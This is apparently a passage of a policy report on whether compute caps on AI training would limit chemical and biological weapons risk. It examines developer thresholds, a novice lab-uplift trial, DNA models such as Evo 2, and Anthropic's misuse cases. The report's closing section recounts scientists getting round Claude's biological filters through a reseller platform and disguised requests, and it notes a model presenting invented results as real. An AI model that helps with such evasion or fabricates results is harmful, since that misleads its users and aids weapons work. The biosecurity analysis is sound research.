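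A warning can also serve as advertising, because a model that might help build a weapon sounds powerful and a company that restrains it sounds responsible. This is a fair reason to discount the headlines, but it explains the documents themselves less well. A company seeking only to impress would hardly have reported that every participant made critical errors, or that its product presented invented results as real. Anthropic accepted drawbacks in its safeguards too, expecting its filters to block some legitimate requests and to increase the computation needed to answer users. Critics also suspect companies of understating the danger, and gentic.news argues that because dangerous abilities are hard to measure, a company that waits for proof will tend to conclude that its model has not crossed a threshold.

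Anthropic said it acted early because it wanted the protections in place before it needed them and expected to spend time improving them. Testing also takes longer as models approach a threshold, and the company could return to its previous safeguards if Level 3 turned out to be unnecessary. These are good reasons for adding filters on limited evidence, but weaker reasons for a compute cap, which would deny everyone the model and which governments could not lift as easily as a company can change its settings.

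### From novices to experts in 2026

Anthropic now divides the risk from chemical and biological weapons into two categories, CB-1 and CB-2. According to hugobowne's notes, *CB Threat Models*, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-1 concerns existing weapons and is close to the old Level 3 threshold, while CB-2 concerns novel weapons.

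Anthropic's claims about the first category have become stronger. In May 2025 it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached Level 3. When it assessed Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it thought the model had probably crossed CB-1, because the model could give specific, usable information that saved even experts substantial time. With safeguards in place, Anthropic put the catastrophic risk at "very low but not negligible". That estimate depends on the safeguards working, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap in them that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026.

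On 26 May 2026, in version 3.3 of its policy, Anthropic revised the definition of its second threshold, which covers novel weapons. The Next Web reports that the test changed from whether a model could "significantly help" with such weapons to whether it can "functionally substitute" for human experts. Two weeks later, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged that it had not reached CB-2. That conclusion would have been much harder to defend under the earlier wording. In its August 2026 risk report, which covers the period up to 15 July, the company applied the revised definition and found that none of its models met it.

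The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts substitution for scarce experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries that the definition now leaves out every other route, such as a model making an existing team much faster without replacing anyone on it. He also notes that the trust that could have requested an outside review of the report did not do so. Still, he expects Anthropic to treat an obviously risky model as if it had crossed the threshold, regardless of the wording. gentic.news reports that the company applied safeguards for both categories to Mythos 5 although it had found that the model met only CB-1, which supports his expectation.

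MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on the later Claude Mythos 5.1, noted that Anthropic's CB-2 judgement depends heavily on tests that require a lot of expert labour. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026, before Mythos 5 came out. If automated tests fall behind, the decision depends increasingly on the opinions of a few specialists who have spent a few days with a model.

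Anthropic also has reasons outside its own tests to be concerned about experts. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites an assessment by the US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Skilled people who want to misuse a model can also disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research. But in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse, every case except one of illicit distillation involved less capable models. Tighter safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models may partly explain this.

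OpenAI's "High" rating soon became routine. The *GPT-5 System Card* applied it to the reasoning model, and the later *GPT-5.6 System Card* applied it to all three models in the family, including the fastest and cheapest. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the largest of the three set records on some of the benchmarks when OpenAI's biological filters were off. Because the rating covers the cheapest model in the family as well as the best, it no longer helps to identify a dangerous level of training compute.

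OpenAI's newer tests include a more forward-looking simulation, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to run several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms, according to the company's account quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). The model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes, with no further guidance once a run had started. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying. The simulation also assumed a well-equipped, advanced facility, which few attackers would have.

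In a separate exercise, two leading experts in pandemic science used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge looking for dangerous ideas. They concluded that the model "shows weakness" at supplying such ideas and struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. The finding is reassuring about novices who want to invent a new weapon, but it has little bearing on novices who want to copy an old one or experts who already have an idea.

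### Chemical weapons

The companies' ratings group chemical weapons with biological ones, but the tests are mostly biological. Anthropic ran no chemical evaluations of its own on Opus 4 and drew on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. The real-time filters it launched with the model covered only biological weapons at first. OpenAI puts both in a single category and uses biological results as the indicator for all of it, reasoning that biological threats could do more harm. Google DeepMind's multiple-choice tests included a chemistry set and its outside testers covered the subject, but its own open-ended questions left chemistry out.

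Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 again put biological and chemical weapons under one label. thezvi makes a fair joke of this by heading his discussion of them "Biological and Technically Also Chemical Weapons Production". The 2.53-fold score is for biological weapons plans and doesn't show how much Opus 4 would help with chemical weapons, where industrial production is more often the obstacle. If governments based a compute ceiling on these documents, they would therefore be setting it by biological risk and assuming that chemical risk follows.

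### What ceiling the warnings imply

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not published the training compute of the three models, so any ceiling has to rely on estimates. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Opus 4 is about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch's benchmark method has an average error of a factor of 2.2, and an error of that size could put the true figure as low as 7 × 10^25 or as high as 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

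That range applies to the training methods of early 2025. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer in November 2026 could reach the same ability with about a fifth as much compute. A cap introduced then would have to be set between about 1.3 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP to prevent developers from training a new model with the same ability.

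A government might instead ignore "cannot rule out" warnings and act only on the firmer finding that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. That model's compute is also unpublished. Extending the estimates for Opus 4 and Grok 4 to March 2026, at the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, gives roughly 6 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. This is little more than a guess, because it assumes Anthropic kept up with the trend.

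| A cap meant to prevent | Ceiling just below, FLOP | Distance below a 2026 frontier of 2 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| A new Opus 4, using early-2025 methods | 7 × 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^26 | 6 to 29 times |
| A new Opus 4, using late-2026 methods | 1.3 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25 | About 30 to 150 times |
| A new Mythos Preview, using early-2026 methods | 6 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27 | 1.3 to 3 times |

The highest ceiling is more than a hundred times the lowest. Uncertainty about Opus 4's compute, improvements in training methods and the choice between a precautionary warning and a firmer finding each account for a factor of roughly five. Better disclosure would remove the first, but the last is a political judgement about how much evidence a ban requires. The distances in the table also depend on whether the frontier has kept growing. If Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is still the largest model, the first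 row is only 1.5 to 7 times below the frontier.

None of the ceilings in the draft treaties matches the precautionary reading well. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* propose a cap of 10^27 FLOP, which would allow almost seven times the estimated compute of Opus 4. MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP is about a thirteenth of the lowest figure in the table. That leaves a wide margin for error and further efficiency gains, but it would also prohibit many models that no developer has flagged.

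Two of the three warnings would also be hard to address by limiting the main training run. SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent improved on o3 mainly where it could search and combine documents, an advantage that came from tools and further training. Google DeepMind describes Deep Think as an enhanced member of the Gemini 2.5 family that explores several lines of reasoning at once. If it shares its main training run with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a cap on that run could have prevented Deep Think only by also preventing Gemini 2.5 Pro and any smaller model that the same techniques could raise to Deep Think's level.

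## The Active Site laboratory trial: does AI help novices?

The developers' tests in 2025 covered knowledge, plans and computer work, but did not show whether a model could help an untrained person succeed in a laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested this between June and August 2025 with models of the same generation, in the largest randomised trial of its kind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported that 4 of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. Luca Righetti, a senior author, had suggested designing tests clear enough to justify a pause in AI development, but this trial's result was not that clear.

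### Eight weeks without a teacher

The recruits were adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so they probably knew more biology than the average person. All took a four-hour course on using language models before being randomly split into two groups. Each group could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The internet group could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but could not ask anyone for help. The AI group could use the same sources and also the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

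Participants attempted five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Hong and colleagues treated growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus as the core sequence. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The people assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them.

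A weapons effort would be harder than the trial's tasks because the trial supplied the laboratory and the materials, kept the tasks separate and simplified the DNA assembly. But an attacker could also do things the participants could not, such as study at home, ask another person for advice or continue after eight weeks. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had one representative on its advisory board, though Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design.

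### Why nine completions settle so little

The AI group's completion rate was 5.2% and the internet group's was 6.6%, a ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). If 6.6% is the true rate for people with only the internet, the rate with AI could plausibly be from 1.6% to 17%. The results are therefore consistent with the models having no effect, reducing a novice's chance of finishing, or more than doubling it.

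The interval is so wide because only nine people finished. If two more people in the AI group had finished and two fewer in the internet group, the ratio would have been almost 2. Chance could easily produce a change that large among 153 people, for example if more of the most able novices happened to be in one group.

Nearly everyone had expected more participants to finish. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would do so. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), which produced forecasts of 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. At the much lower rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance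 of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to about 12%, and about a 73% chance of detecting a rise to 17%.

Even so, the trial would probably have detected a very large effect. Active Site concluded in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives some confidence that mid-2025 models did not have such an effect.

### Signs of a smaller effect

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 novices could complete a task with the internet, about 28 could do so with AI. They put the probability of any positive effect at about 86%. However, they had not planned this analysis in advance, which makes it less reliable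 than a planned test.

AI helped most clearly with growing cells, which 68.8% of the AI group managed, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the pipetting exercise into 22 steps. More of the AI group than of the internet group completed each step, except for the final step of assembling DNA.

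The estimated gain in completing the core sequence was only 1.32-fold, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A 1.4-fold gain on each of three independent tasks would have multiplied to almost threefold. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but struggled to get correct answers about assembling DNA, and completing the sequence required both.

### Wrong advice in the transcripts

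Some commentators thought the trial confirmed that manual skill was the main obstacle. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND tested this explanation by reviewing participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, focused on one decision in the DNA task. Before joining any DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. They could do this at a computer, without any manual skill.

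In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group had requested materials, and 56 of them appeared to have chosen correctly. Only 12 produced the correct DNA, so most seemed to have failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore looked at what each person used in their last attempt. They found that 27 people had used a wrong combination and another 4 had used the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded.

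| Stage of the DNA task, AI group | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made choices that could have worked | 56 | 29 |
| Produced the correct DNA | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those who chose well | 21% | 41% |

If all 60 had chosen well and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have produced the correct DNA instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic, because people who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those who didn't choose well might have failed later anyway.

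The recount in the table covers only the AI group, so it does not show that the models misled people more often than web searches did. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, and that the models frequently gave incorrect sequences and recommended unsuitable materials. Joe Torres, another senior author of the trial, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

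According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes found in the transcripts. They also handle badly written questions much better, which matters because novices often do not know what to ask. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift, but that would not show that larger training runs caused the improvement, since the newer models also differ in their post-training.

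Newer models still make mistakes in planning this kind of work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested whether models can design complete DNA assembly experiments. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and solved only 36 of the 50 problems that required a full protocol, even with ten attempts at each. The models could handle many individual steps but did not reliably combine them into a working plan. They rarely failed because they lacked basic knowledge. The trial's DNA task was simpler than these problems, so a model could give a novice the right answer on that task and still fail at a more realistic design.

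As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models. The evidence that newer models would help novices more comes from the models' answers to questions, and the 2025 trial showed that laboratory results can fall far short of what such answers suggest.

### What the same generation of models did on a computer

On written and computer-based tasks, models from the same period helped novices substantially. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them problems from eight sets, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. People worked either with several AI models or with only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% for those with only the internet and just over 17% for those with AI, a little more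 than three times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed to measure whether someone can troubleshoot virology experiments. Each question lists several statements about a laboratory problem, and the person must identify every correct one. Low scores are easy to misread because an expert who judges four of five statements correctly gets no credit for the question. Someone guessing at random would get a five-statement question right about 3% of the time, since it has 32 possible answers.

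| Who took the Virology Capabilities Test | Average score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with only the internet | 5.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Experts without AI | 22.2% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Novices with mid-2025 models | 27.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Leading 2026 models alone | 55% to 61% | Hindustan Times |

Novices with AI did slightly better than experts, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models alone did better than novices using them. Some novices may have rejected a model's correct answers because they could not tell them from wrong ones. About half of the novices with AI expressed uncertainty when models disagreed.

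The test is narrower than its name might suggest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer model, notes that the questions exclude explicitly hazardous material and do not measure whether someone could carry out an attack from start to finish. It also reports results only for questions without images, on which experts averaged 21.1%. The Beam report puts the test at 279 questions, while Hindustan Times puts it at 322.

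Two details limit what the study by Zhang and colleagues adds to the laboratory trial. Only ten people answered the written questions, including those on virology, though each answered many of them. AI also gave no advantage on a long virology design exercise, where people with AI averaged 53.4% and people without it 58.2%. Everyone had received the key research paper for the exercise, so those without AI did not have to find it. The comparison is weakened because Zhang and colleagues accidentally left out part of the instructions, but it suggests that much of AI's benefit on other tasks came from finding information. About 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

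The studies are consistent with each other because they test different tasks. A written question supplies the relevant facts and requires only an answer. In the laboratory, a novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it well enough for a model to help, recognise a bad reply and then act on a good one, often over several days. A high score on the Virology Capabilities Test is therefore a reason to run a laboratory trial, but it cannot replace one.

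### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that the need for it limits how much AI can add to the danger. She compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone else and by failing repeatedly under supervision. Students sometimes need more than fifty attempts before they can transfer a liquid properly. Instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades, so in her view finding them faster doesn't solve the harder problem of acquiring the skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, likewise states that skill is often the main barrier for an untrained person.

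In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio's Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) say this argument groups easy skills with hard ones. They estimate that manual techniques take days to learn with supervision or weeks without it, and that following a protocol and recognising common failures take weeks to months. They think learning to adapt a protocol to new conditions or diagnose an undocumented failure can take years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to causing harm needs only the basic skills. They point out that 7,500 students, some still at school, enter an annual competition to engineer biological systems.

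The trial gives each side some support. Its planners had expected growing cells to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet 42 of the 76 people with only the internet managed it within eight weeks. This fits SecureBio's estimates better than Olvera's comparison with surgery. The student competition is weaker evidence because its teams usually have instructors and a working laboratory. But very few people in the trial completed the whole core sequence, which supports Olvera. She adds that the trial used a relatively simple virus and did not cover deployment, which has engineering problems of its own. The recount of the DNA task weakens her reading of the trial but does not refute it, since 17 of the 29 people who had chosen well still failed.

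The disagreement is about whether an attacker would need only routine skills or would also have to solve problems that no written source covers. Outsiders cannot easily check SecureBio's claim about the simplest route, because defending it fully would require dangerous detail. Hindustan Times describes knowing why a delicate experiment failed, and how to fix it, as an essential skill that nobody can learn from a textbook alone. The Virology Capabilities Test measures a written form of that skill, and models now do much better on it than individual experts. Some expert judgement can evidently be put into words, at least when someone has already described the fault accurately.

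If novices can learn the manual skills by themselves, the remaining obstacle is knowing what to do, and a model that gives reliable advice could remove much of it. If the manual skills are the main obstacle, a better model will change less, and a cap on training compute would prevent less. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and a cap would not affect YouTube.

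### What result would trigger a cap

Companies and governments worry about novices largely because there are so many of them. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim says that most people do not want to commit terrorism, and the article adds that those who do rarely have the expertise for a biological attack. A model that gave many more people the expertise would increase the number who have both the intent and the ability. Whether a model helps novices is therefore a reasonable criterion for a cap, though it would miss a model that helped only trained scientists.

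A government using this criterion would have to decide in advance which results would trigger a cap. It could require proof of harm and introduce a cap only if the whole 95% interval lay above 1, which the Active Site result would not have satisfied. The government could instead require proof of safety and introduce a cap unless the trial excluded an uplift above some limit. Because the Active Site interval extends to 2.62, the result would have triggered a cap if the limit were a doubling, but not if it were a tripling.

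Both rules depend heavily on the size of the trial. A small trial will rarely prove either harm or safety, so the choice of rule largely decides the outcome in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% by the usual statistical standard, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Active Site had. The original trial cost $1.9 million, according to a post by one of the researchers published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. If the cost rose in proportion, the larger trial would cost about $8 million. That is a small price for better evidence about a ban on models such as Grok 4, since it is less than 2% of the estimated $490 million that xAI spent on training that model.

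A ratio alone would also be a poor trigger. If AI raised the success rate from 0.1% to 0.3%, it would add two successes per thousand attempts. A rise from 6.6% to 17% would add about a hundred, although the ratio is smaller. The criterion should include the number of extra people who succeed, and the tasks should be close enough to the real difficulty for that number to be informative. The comparison group should also have the best freely available models, so that the trial measures marginal uplift. Active Site's internet group had no AI, so even a clear difference between its groups would have overstated what a cap could prevent.

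A trial's results will always concern older models than those in use, because researchers need time to settle on a design, recruit people, give them weeks in the laboratory and analyse the results. According to METR, the Active Site trial took four people more than a year. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only well into their eight weeks, and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week.

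Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, eight months after the trial began. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the two trends together are equivalent to about a sixfold increase in training compute over eight months. Even if the trial had found strong uplift, developers could by then have trained a new model of the same ability with about half the original compute. A cap based on the result would have to be set that much lower, and the models tested would already be in wide use.

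Some of this delay is avoidable. The METR post suggests that researchers could run later trials faster now that they know how, and that AI companies could share the cost or government institutes could run the trials. Researchers could also ask each new model questions from old trials, as SecureBio and RAND did, and begin a full trial when the answers improve sharply. Developers could even let novices use a model in the laboratory before its release, though they would have to delay the release for several months. They could then withhold that model because of the result, but a cap on training compute could only prevent the next one, because the first would have been trained before the trial began.

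## Evo 2 and AI help for trained scientists

A trained virologist has little use for the step-by-step guidance that Active Site's novices needed. AI could instead help by designing something new or speeding up work the virologist's team already knows how to do. The design tools are mostly biological models, which developers train on DNA, RNA or protein sequences rather than ordinary text, using a small fraction of a chatbot's training compute. A compute cap set for chatbots would affect almost none of them.

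### A language model for DNA

Researchers from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, and from Stanford University, Nvidia and elsewhere developed Evo 2, one of the largest biological models. DNA is a chain of four chemical units, usually written as the letters A, C, G and T. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* how they trained the model to predict the next letter, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word. They used 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms.

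A model that predicts DNA well has two main uses. A researcher can compare the probability the model assigns to a gene with and without a mutation, and a sharp drop suggests that the mutation is harmful. The researcher can also give the model the beginning of a genome (an organism's complete set of DNA) and have it generate the rest. When Brixi and colleagues did this with a small bacterium, nearly 70% of the genes Evo 2 generated resembled known families, compared with 18% for its predecessor, Evo 1. They did not build the bacterium, so the test measured only resemblance.

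The larger version of Evo 2 has 40.3 billion parameters, and each letter of DNA counts as one token:

6 × (40.3 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP

This matches the developers' own estimate. The figure is about two-thirds of the compute for DeepSeek-V3 and less than 0.5% of Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. Among the draft treaties, only those with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have prohibited Evo 2, and the technical body in MIRI's agreement could have made an exception for it.

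Anyone can download Evo 2, along with its code and training data, so its developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. When they tried to make the model produce proteins from human viruses, its output was effectively random. They caution that further training on a specific task might undo this protection.

### Sixteen viruses that kill bacteria

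The best-known result from the Evo models appeared in *Science* in August 2026. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used the models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They started from ΦX174, a natural bacteriophage that biologists have studied for decades, with 11 genes and about 5,400 letters of DNA. After training the models further on about 15,000 related genomes, they generated thousands of candidates, discarded the implausible ones by computer and had nearly 300 made, of which 16 worked.

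One of the sixteen viruses differed from every known natural genome by about 7%, enough to count as a new species under some classification rules. King and colleagues also tested a mixture of the designed viruses on two strains of bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174. The mixture overcame the resistance after one round of regrowth in one strain and two in the other, while a mixture of natural relatives had not done so after five rounds. This success was partly due to evolution, because the successful viruses had combined pieces of several designs and picked up new mutations.

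None of these viruses can infect a person (The New York Times, 2026). The experiment also depended on a harmless template, a specialist laboratory and much trial and error. Researchers can see within hours whether a design works in a dish of bacteria, but an attacker designing a human virus would have no comparably quick or safe way to learn whether it spread between people. With a success rate of one in twenty, most designs would fail.

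Still, earlier work with these models had produced systems of only a few genes, so a working genome is a considerable advance. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University wrote in a commentary, quoted by Common Dreams, that people can now compose viral genomes with AI but lack the governance to steer this safely. "Viral genomes" is accurate, but a general reader could easily take it to include the genomes of human viruses, which nobody has shown AI can compose.

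The amount of compute matters more for a cap. King and colleagues used Evo 1, which took 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP to train, and a version of Evo 2 with 7 billion parameters, which took at most about 10^23. They did not use the large version of Evo 2. The extra training on related viruses took only about 3 × 10^18 FLOP for each pass through the data. MIRI's agreement would start monitoring at more than three thousand times that amount.

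### The 10^23 threshold of 2023

For models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", the US executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP, a thousand times lower than the general one. Halstead writes in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that developers of models above this threshold had to report their plans and how they were managing risks, including any tests for dangerous abilities and protections against theft.

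The order did not explain the difference, but the likely reason is that biological models are small. None came near 10^26 FLOP, so a single threshold at that level would have covered none of them. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP had the same problem. Halstead adds that the AI Act's rules for large models apply only to general-purpose models, which most biological tools are not.

Even the lower threshold covered very few models. Halstead's main text says it may have applied to one existing model, while his appendix lists xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Galactica. Heim and Koessler also put the number at one in July 2024. xTrimoPGLM-100B and ESM3 are both protein models, but a Chinese company developed xTrimoPGLM-100B with Tsinghua University, so a US order had little power over it. Meta's Galactica learned mostly from scientific papers and probably did not count as a model trained primarily on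 sequences. ESM3, from the American company EvolutionaryScale, is therefore the only clear case.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that the order also did not say whether fine-tuning counted towards the general threshold.

Evo 2 came out in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. Training it took more than twenty times the compute that would have triggered reporting under the order. No federal reporting requirement has replaced the old one. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, September 2026) described the federal arrangement as voluntary consultation between AI companies and officials. It also reported a complaint from researchers at six universities that developers often release biological models without basic safety assessments. Evo 2's developers did assess their model, though they were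 not required to.

### Why compute is a poor guide to biological tools

The 2023 threshold missed some important tools. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) gives the example of RoseTTAFold, a popular open model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training it took four weeks on eight chips and cost about $10,000. The table compares its compute with that of larger models. The figure for the smaller Evo 2 comes from applying the usual formula to its 2.4 trillion training letters.

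| Model | Subject | Training compute, FLOP | Compared with the 10^23 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | Protein shapes | At most 3.7 × 10^20 | 270 times below |
| Evo 1 | DNA | 1.26 × 10^22 | 8 times below |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | DNA | About 1 × 10^23 | At the threshold |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | 6 × 10^23 | 6 times above |
| ESM3 | Proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 times above |
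| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | DNA | 2.25 × 10^24 | 22 times above |

The models in the table do different jobs, which is Halstead's main objection to ranking biological tools by compute. Chatbots are similar enough that the one trained with more compute is usually better at most things, but a tool that predicts protein shapes and a tool that writes genomes can't be compared this way. Training data also matters a great deal. The large Evo 2 used the most compute of any model in the table, yet it is useless for designing human viruses because its developers left the relevant data out of its training. A much smaller model trained on that data could be more dangerous.

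Regulators can learn something from training compute when they compare models of the same kind. Evo 2 writes more plausible bacterial genes than Evo 1, partly because of better training data, and its large version responds to some features of DNA that the small one misses. Regulators could therefore use a compute threshold to choose the strongest models in a family for closer inspection. However, Brixi and colleagues also found that designs improved steadily when Evo 2 generated more candidates and kept the best. A limit on training compute does not cover this computation, because it happens after training.

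Enforcement would also be harder. Only a handful of companies train frontier chatbots, but Halstead says that many research groups in many countries build biological tools, and that most of these groups publish their models for anyone to download. He proposes that governments regularly review the published evidence on existing tools to decide which ones need rules.

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and three colleagues, describes a starker example from chemistry. A drug company used a small model to propose new medicines, and the model normally steered away from toxic molecules. When the researchers made it look for them instead, it proposed 40,000 candidates in less than six hours on the company's own server, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic.

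They did not publish the compute, but a generous estimate is about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, which assumes eight A100 chips running at their peak rate for six hours. That is about 20,000 times less than the lowest ceiling in any of the draft treaties. The estimate excludes the model's earlier training, but the model was tiny compared with a chatbot.

Urbina and colleagues made none of the molecules, and a prediction of toxicity can be wrong. A shortage of ideas has also rarely held back chemical weapons programmes. Effective agents have been known for most of a century, and the hard part is producing and delivering them. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that AI makes a chemical attack more likely, but it strongly suggests that a cap on training compute would not prevent this kind of help.

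### The scientists Anthropic blocked

General models can help trained people too, and a compute cap would restrict those models more. In August 2026, Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Hindustan Times that its model Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. In September, its threat intelligence report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave the first detailed public account by an AI company of scientists using its models for work that might support biological weapons.

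It describes five cases. In one, from May, Anthropic's filters stopped a request for help with a grant application. The proposed experiments would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that resold Claude access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days and used other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse.

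In the second case, a researcher was planning experiments on how a dangerous animal virus adapts to mammals. Because of the filters on stronger models, the researcher could use only two of Anthropic's weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. They exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks, and Anthropic judged the models' help to be limited and mainly clerical.

The other three scientists got more help. For one, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for research on poxviruses in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The filters allowed it because the stated purpose was to weaken the virus. The other two used Claude to study or redesign toxins, and one told it to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic says the filters let most of this through by design, because they are meant to keep known weapons away from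 novices. Most headlines used the word "blocked", which describes the first case much better than these three, since the company stopped these users later by banning their accounts.

Outsiders could verify little of this. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, and said that it does "not assert that they intended harm". The secrecy is reasonable because exposure could endanger innocent people, but it also prevents anyone else from investigating. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that two former US officials, Andrew Weber and Susan Monarez, reviewed Anthropic's report before publication, but he does not say that they saw the conversations.

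Weber called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, which goes well beyond what Anthropic claimed. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether the military institute's research was meant for weapons. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

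Anthropic also had interests of its own. The report argues for giving powerful biological abilities only to verified users, a policy Anthropic already favours, and ABC7's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) mentions that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. It also quotes the computer scientist John Thickstun saying it is uncomfortable for AI companies to make such judgements without democratic oversight.

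The cases are decent evidence that scientists connected to states want these models enough to disguise who they are. It is hard to infer uplift from them, because nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without Claude. Anthropic says the cases do not show that Claude is bringing a biological threat closer.

### How the choice of criterion moves the ceiling

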